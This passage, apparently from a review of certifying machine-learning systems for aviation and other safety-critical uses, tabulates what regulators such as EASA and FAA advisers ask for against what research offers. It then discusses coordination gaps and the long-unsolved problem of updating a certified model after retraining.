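| Evidence requested | Who asks for it | What the research offers |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that a network has a stated property | EASA, as part of robustness | Eight families of methods in Newcomb and Ochoa, with little real-world validation |
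| Data and tests that cover the operating conditions | EASA and the bodies in Abeywickrama and colleagues | A method in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*; reviewers still ask for more varied data |
| A specification to check against | Salay and colleagues | Partial specifications, from two of the same authors |
| Proof that operators can intervene | The bodies in Abeywickrama and colleagues | The 2026 American report recommends more research on people working with AI |
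| A way to update a certified model | The FAA's advisers | Newcomb and Ochoa list the link between training and verification as a gap |

The table is a rough comparison, because the reviews used different search rules and the requests concern different machines. Poor coordination may also explain part of the mismatch. In their 2020 report on American workshops, Topcu and colleagues called for benchmarks, test beds and a catalogue of existing capabilities, and found "no national research program searching for answers". DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme was then in its third year. It was a military programme and the workshops covered a much wider subject, but the finding suggests that even a well-funded response to a gap can seem small to the rest of the field.

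The problem in the last row of the table has been unresolved for years. Salay and colleagues warned in 2017 that retraining a network can change its internal structure arbitrarily, even if it behaves much as before, which makes it hard to reuse an earlier safety assessment. In 2023, the FAA's advisers were still asking for an update procedure.
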